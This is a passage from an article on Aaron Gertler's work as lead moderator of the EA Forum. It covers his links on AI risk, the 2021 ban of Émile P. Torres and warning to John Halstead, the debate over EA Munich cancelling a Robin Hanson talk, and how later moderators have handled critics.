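On 16 July 2020 he posted a link to "A list of good heuristics that the case for AI X-risk fails". The heuristics are sensible rules of thumb, such as that predictions of doom are usually wrong. A skeptic might share such a list as a reason to dismiss AI risk, but a believer might also share it to help others understand the skeptics. Three months earlier he had linked to "On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines", which parodies arguments that machines can never be smarter than humans by pretending to prove that they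 can never be larger. The two links suggest that, as an editor, he was looking for interesting reading on both sides, but neither shows what he believed.

In April 2020 Gertler shared the blogger Scott Alexander's review of *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on existential risk, and that August he posted a selection of quotations from Ord. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a century at about one in ten, higher than for any other single risk he considers. Gertler's interest in the book doesn't mean he agreed with that estimate, and he isn't known for one of his own. In June 2021 he asked users for an example of recent, tangible progress in AI safety research. He may have doubted the field, or he may have often had to explain it to newcomers and wanted a good example.

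His highest-scoring post of 2019, at 127 karma, presented data from a survey on priorities at the EA Leaders Forum, a gathering of people from the movement's main organizations. Publishing such a survey can influence readers who defer to leaders. Critics can also dispute the leaders' views more easily once they are public.

Since he left, he has posted mostly about topics other than AI. He published eight posts from January 2025 to June 2026, and none has AI in its title. Several are about giving and his reasons for it, and in the latest he urged readers to speak up for eradicating mosquitoes in the United States.

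## How did he handle heated threads?

Gertler seldom banned people. By his own count, the moderators banned two people other than spammers in roughly the first two and a half years after the relaunch. One was Émile P. Torres, a philosopher and harsh critic of longtermism who then published as Phil Torres. If the moderators had banned Torres for criticizing longtermism, they would have been shielding one of the main arguments for working on AI risk.

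### The quarrel over Torres's book

In a short book subtitled *The Case Against Longtermism*, Torres argued that longtermism depends on total utilitarianism (the view that we should maximize the sum of everyone's wellbeing). Torres also argued that longtermism could justify mass surveillance or even mass killing to prevent extinction, and that it reinforces white supremacy by favoring the rich over the poor. Haydn Belfield replied on 8 March 2021 in *Response to Torres’ ‘The Case Against Longtermism’* (Belfield, 2021). Belfield agreed that many of the criticisms were true of Nick Bostrom's work, but thought newer versions of longtermism, such as Toby Ord's, avoided them because people can care about future generations without being utilitarians.

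Torres took some of the evidence from the philosopher Nick Beckstead's doctoral thesis, which said that, other things being equal, saving a life in a rich country now seemed substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, because richer countries innovate more and their workers produce more. The user who had put Torres's book on a course syllabus called the passage very objectionable. Another user thought the claim might be called white supremacist in the scholarly sense, which refers to a system in which white people keep most of the power and wealth, but stressed that Beckstead was not a white supremacist. Julia Wise replied that around the time of the thesis, Beckstead was giving 10% of a graduate stipend to charities fighting global poverty.

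Much of the rest was about Torres personally. John Halstead, who had won two Forum prizes, wrote that Torres accused people of white supremacy because of personal vendettas, and had called him a white supremacist for much of the past two years. In a second comment, he said Torres had also called him and others Nazis. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, co-director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), added that Torres had visited the centre for only a couple of months but had, perhaps not deliberately, misrepresented themselves as working there.

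Torres denied ever having called Halstead a white supremacist. They also swore at Ó hÉigeartaigh, called him a jerk, repeatedly accused him of lying, and asked how someone who lied so much about a colleague could still have a job.

### The ban and the warning

On 12 May 2021, about two months after Belfield's post, Gertler announced in the comments on *Response to Torres’ ‘The Case Against Longtermism’* that the moderators had banned Torres for one year. He posted the message as lead moderator, but several moderators had written it after a long discussion. They based the ban on Torres's comments in the thread and "a pattern of antagonistic behavior". The name-calling and swearing broke the rule against unnecessary rudeness.

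The moderators had also looked into the accusations of lying, using screenshots from both sides. Torres had still listed CSER as an employer on Facebook and LinkedIn after leaving. The moderators considered this an easy mistake to make, but they didn't think Ó hÉigeartaigh had lied by pointing it out. They added that the ban had nothing to do with Torres's academic work, and that other users could still share it, quote it and argue for it.

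Alongside the ban, Gertler warned Halstead for making strong accusations without evidence. He acknowledged that Halstead had since shown him evidence that the claims were broadly correct. The warning concerned only how Halstead had presented them.

Halstead was surprised and disappointed. He gave a reason for each thing he had left out:

- Some of the evidence was in private Facebook messages. He did not want to publish them without Torres's permission, or to contact Torres to ask for it.
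- He did not want to link to the piece that called him a racist, and thought that anyone familiar with Torres's work would know about it anyway.
- One screenshot contained sexual allegations about celebrities, and showing it would have been unfair to them.

Another user, who had backed Halstead and added accusations of their own, also without evidence, thought it unfair to single him out. A third thought that if moderators penalized people for how they worded true complaints, others would stay quiet about bad behavior. A fourth pointed out that the comment had 143 karma at the time and that moderators very rarely warned anyone over something so popular.

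Gertler replied at length and conceded a good deal. He wrote that he had drafted the warning himself and that the other moderators had only reviewed and approved it. He apologized to Halstead for not raising the matter privately first. He said "warning" was the wrong word, because he hadn't meant that Halstead was close to a ban, only that the comments went against a norm and that this was avoidable. He also agreed that it had been unfair to warn Halstead alone, and thought it might have been better to post a general reminder with examples from several users.

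Gertler still upheld the norm. A fairly new user had written to him, confused about why people were attacking Torres for using language much like their own, and why they downvoted Torres's denials without disproving them. A link to Torres's public article about Halstead would have answered one of those questions. Gertler imagined showing the thread to a stranger from Twitter, who might conclude that Halstead was right, but might also conclude that a popular insider was helping to get a critic "cancelled for wrongthink", an impression that evidence was the best way to prevent.

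He also disclosed that he had had unpleasant dealings with Torres "several times over". That was partly why he insisted on the norm, because he didn't want it to depend on how popular or pleasant the accused person was. If someone accused Gertler of calling them a Nazi, he would hope they included a link, and he wanted the same for Torres. The comment had 143 karma, but he was very wary of letting valued users bend the rules.

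This seems right to me as a rule for a public forum, though "seems right" depends on keeping the demand small.

 Halstead could have met it with one link to a published article, without exposing any private messages or naming any celebrities.

### Did the moderators punish criticism or conduct?

The best evidence that the moderators punished conduct is that they let other users defend and discuss Torres's views. Users who partly agreed with Torres about Beckstead's thesis argued in the same thread, and no moderator objected. The ban announcement linked to another user's defense of some of Torres's views. People also kept discussing Torres's work during the ban. In October 2021, for example, users commented on a Forum post suggesting that Torres's new essay in the magazine *Aeon* might be good.

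The case for the other reading rests on unequal treatment. Torres got a year's ban, while Halstead got a warning that Gertler largely took back. In his protest against the warning, Halstead called Torres vindictive and spoke of a "lifelong persecution complex", and Gertler did not object to the phrase in his long reply. The "pattern" in the announcement is also hard to reconcile with Gertler's later statement that Torres's comments before this thread had been generally unremarkable, except for one bitter exchange of a kind that many users have once in a while. The announcement also mentioned no earlier warning to Torres.

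The moderators seem to have banned Torres for conduct, but a year was a heavy penalty for it. Gertler's history with Torres made the decision harder to trust, and he would have done better to mention that history in the announcement or leave the decision to colleagues. Whatever the motive, the ban kept one of longtermism's most persistent critics from answering posts about their own work for a year, including *Phil Torres’ article*, where users shared and discussed a later essay by Torres. One commenter there saw no need to investigate Torres's claims of intimidation and silencing, partly because it seemed very unlikely that people they knew would do such things.

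The ban was due to end in May 2022. That autumn, after Gertler had left, the moderators said they had strong reason to believe that Torres had used a second account to evade the ban, and they banned Torres until 1 October 2042. Their short notice did not include the evidence. Moderators had promised never to share information about IP addresses, so they may not have been able to publish much of it, but outsiders could not check the claim. One user later complained that the team had banned a critic for 20 years over something probably minor and harmless. Another argued, about a similar case, that moderation means little if people can ignore a ban by opening a new account.

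### The cancelled Robin Hanson talk

In August 2020, nine months before the Torres ban, Gertler joined a dispute over free speech as a participant. EA Munich, a small volunteer group, had invited the economist Robin Hanson to give an online talk about reforming tort law, but its organizers voted to cancel it because of his controversial writing on other subjects. Hanson was an early ally of the movement who had debated Eliezer Yudkowsky about how suddenly AI might overtake humans. Before the vote, the organizers had asked CEA for advice. Its staff told them there was no clear right answer and mostly discussed how to handle any conflict.

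Gertler had not taken part in those conversations. He wrote a post about them in his free time, labelled it as his personal views and described it as "a lot of pent-up venting". It was a long list of points, some against the cancellation and some in defense of the organizers. He thought that groups should generally choose speakers for their best ideas, not avoid them for their worst, and that the *Slate* article the organizers had cited against Hanson was uncharitable. But he also thought that a small group had a good reason not to host a speaker if most of its members didn't want him, and that critics had been unkind to volunteers who had to write a public statement in a hurry. In the comments he said that he personally disagreed with the decision to cancel but thought CEA had been right to leave it to the group.

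To explain what a group might lose by hosting Hanson, Gertler imagined a survivor of sexual abuse who looks Hanson up, finds his writing about rape, and decides to have nothing more to do with effective altruism. Oliver Habryka of LessWrong replied that a community could not accommodate people who would leave over a speaker's views on an unrelated topic without driving out many others. Another user thought hosting such speakers would drive away more people than excluding them, since there are many survivors of abuse and few speakers with a record like Hanson's. Neither had figures on who had left or stayed away.

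Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, had a broader worry. Dai argued that academia, journalism and publishing had all come to punish people for unpopular opinions, even though many people inside them disliked this, and that the same could happen wherever opponents of such punishment were afraid to speak, even if they were the majority. Several people in the movement had told Dai privately that they were worried but could not say so in public. Dai was alarmed that the person responsible for the Forum had written about finding the right balance without mentioning the danger of a slippery slope.

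Gertler replied that he got similar messages from people on both sides. Some feared "cancel culture", others feared people hostile to social justice, and most believed their opponents dominated online discussion. He concluded that people who took either side risked angering the other. He added that writing for this audience was intimidating on any subject. People had asked him whether treating climate change as a serious risk would hurt their reputations, and the philosopher Will MacAskill had had anxiety dreams about a post on longtermism. Gertler had seen worrying incidents but not a pattern, and he thought slow growth was a bigger threat to the movement.

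Dai answered that by the time a pattern was clear, it might be too late to act. A movement can try something else if it grows too slowly, but it may not be able to restore open debate once that is lost. This is a good reason to act early if the danger is real, but neither this argument nor the private messages show how likely the danger is. People who feared cancel culture had a reason to write to Dai, who had spoken up about it. Gertler probably heard from a wider range of people, but his messages weren't a random sample either.

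Larks, who wrote the annual reviews of AI alignment research, published a much longer critique that October, *Avoiding Munich's Mistakes* (Larks, 2020). Larks agreed that the decision belonged to the group, but thought CEA still owed the organizers the best possible advice. The organizers had worried that Hanson's statements might undo some of the progress of feminism, and a CEA staff member had suggested that they tone down this claim. Larks thought CEA should have told them that the claim was wildly exaggerated, asked them to reconsider, and explained that disinviting a speaker is more serious than never inviting one. Larks also questioned whether the group really wanted to avoid controversy, since it had hosted a talk on psychedelic drugs the month before.

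Larks's deeper argument was that a movement that shuns people for strange ideas may also shun whoever would have found its next important cause. Work on existential risk and on animals had once seemed absurd or offensive to most people. The argument is persuasive as a defense of strange ideas, but less persuasive as a defense of every unpleasant way of presenting them. On that point, Larks quoted the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who thought Hanson's gift for original ideas was hard to separate from his abrasive style.

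A CEA staff member who had advised the organizers agreed with many of Larks's concerns and regretted not discussing the trade-offs with them more, but also saw real drawbacks to pressing groups to host speakers they did not want. In December 2020, CEA's annual review and the Forum Prize announcement both linked to Larks's post. People were criticizing Gertler and his employer on the site he ran, and he answered them with arguments.

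### How his successors apply the rules

The current rules are longer than the ones Gertler worked under. The EA Forum's *Guide to norms on the Forum* requires at least civility and bars sneering, snark, trolling, harassment and revealing the names of anonymous users. Moderators promise to be "pretty light on moderation", but to enforce the norms more strictly on sensitive topics. Users can appeal through a form. The list of things moderators may remove still has no explicit rule that personal accusations need evidence, the norm Gertler defended in the Torres thread. As of August 2025, he was still an adviser to the moderation team.

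The team has also published part of its internal handbook as *Some moderation team principles*, written mainly by Lizka Vaintrob and another former staff member. They warned that users who fear arbitrary warnings or bans will stop engaging critically with what they read. Moderators should therefore check their biases, for instance when someone criticizes something they like, and consult the team before banning anyone. They should also remember that people will see them as moderators even when they label a comment as personal opinion, as Gertler did with his post about Hanson.

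Some recent decisions appear in the EA Forum's *Moderator Comments*. Sarah Cheng banned one user for three months for rudeness after an earlier warning. Will Aldred announced a six-month ban for trolling on a user who mostly wrote against what they saw as groupthink in the movement. He admitted he was slightly worried about making the Forum more of an echo chamber. Both bans were shorter than Torres's first ban. When another thread turned into an argument about people's motives, JP Addison suggested spending more time on the arguments themselves, without warning anyone. In hindsight, Gertler wished he had done something similar with Halstead.

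A harder case began in January 2026, when the moderators indefinitely limited Yarrow Bouchard, a prolific critic of the idea that human-level AI is imminent, to two comments a week. Bouchard explained the limit publicly after being unable to continue a discussion. Bouchard saw it as an editorial decision about what kinds of disagreement the moderators wanted, and thought the Forum discouraged criticism of popular ideas such as imminent AI. Bouchard had asked for examples of the offending comments but, by Bouchard's account, received none. Bouchard had also reported people for using the "made me laugh" reaction to mock others, and felt that moderators tolerated worse behavior from users with more popular opinions.

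Toby Tremlett, one of the moderators, rejected almost all of this. He said the problem was how Bouchard disagreed with people, not the disagreement itself. He cited repeated snark, overly literal readings of other people's comments and long, draining arguments. As he remembered it, Bouchard had once written almost a fifth of the Forum's words in a week, and other users had to work hard to correct the misunderstandings in such long comments. He said a rate limit would let Bouchard keep contributing without wearing everyone else out. He added that moderators did act on mocking reactions, usually in private.

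Other users were divided. One expected to disagree with Bouchard about AI but still thought the restriction was unjustified, and said that Bouchard's opponents in those arguments had sometimes behaved worse. Another thanked the moderators. This user had little time to post, and long, combative comments discouraged them from joining in.

Bouchard's disputes were clearly about AI in part, but they also concerned errors in a survey and the place of scientific racism in the movement. Tremlett's explanation would apply equally to someone who wrote at the same length and in the same tone about AI being imminent. Outsiders would need to see the comments behind the decision to check whether moderators would treat that person the same way. Tremlett conceded that it was unfair to leave Bouchard to explain the limit to other users, and said the team should probably start publishing its decisions again.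 He had been reluctant because a public rebuke embarrasses people more than a private message does, and can be harsh for a minor breach.
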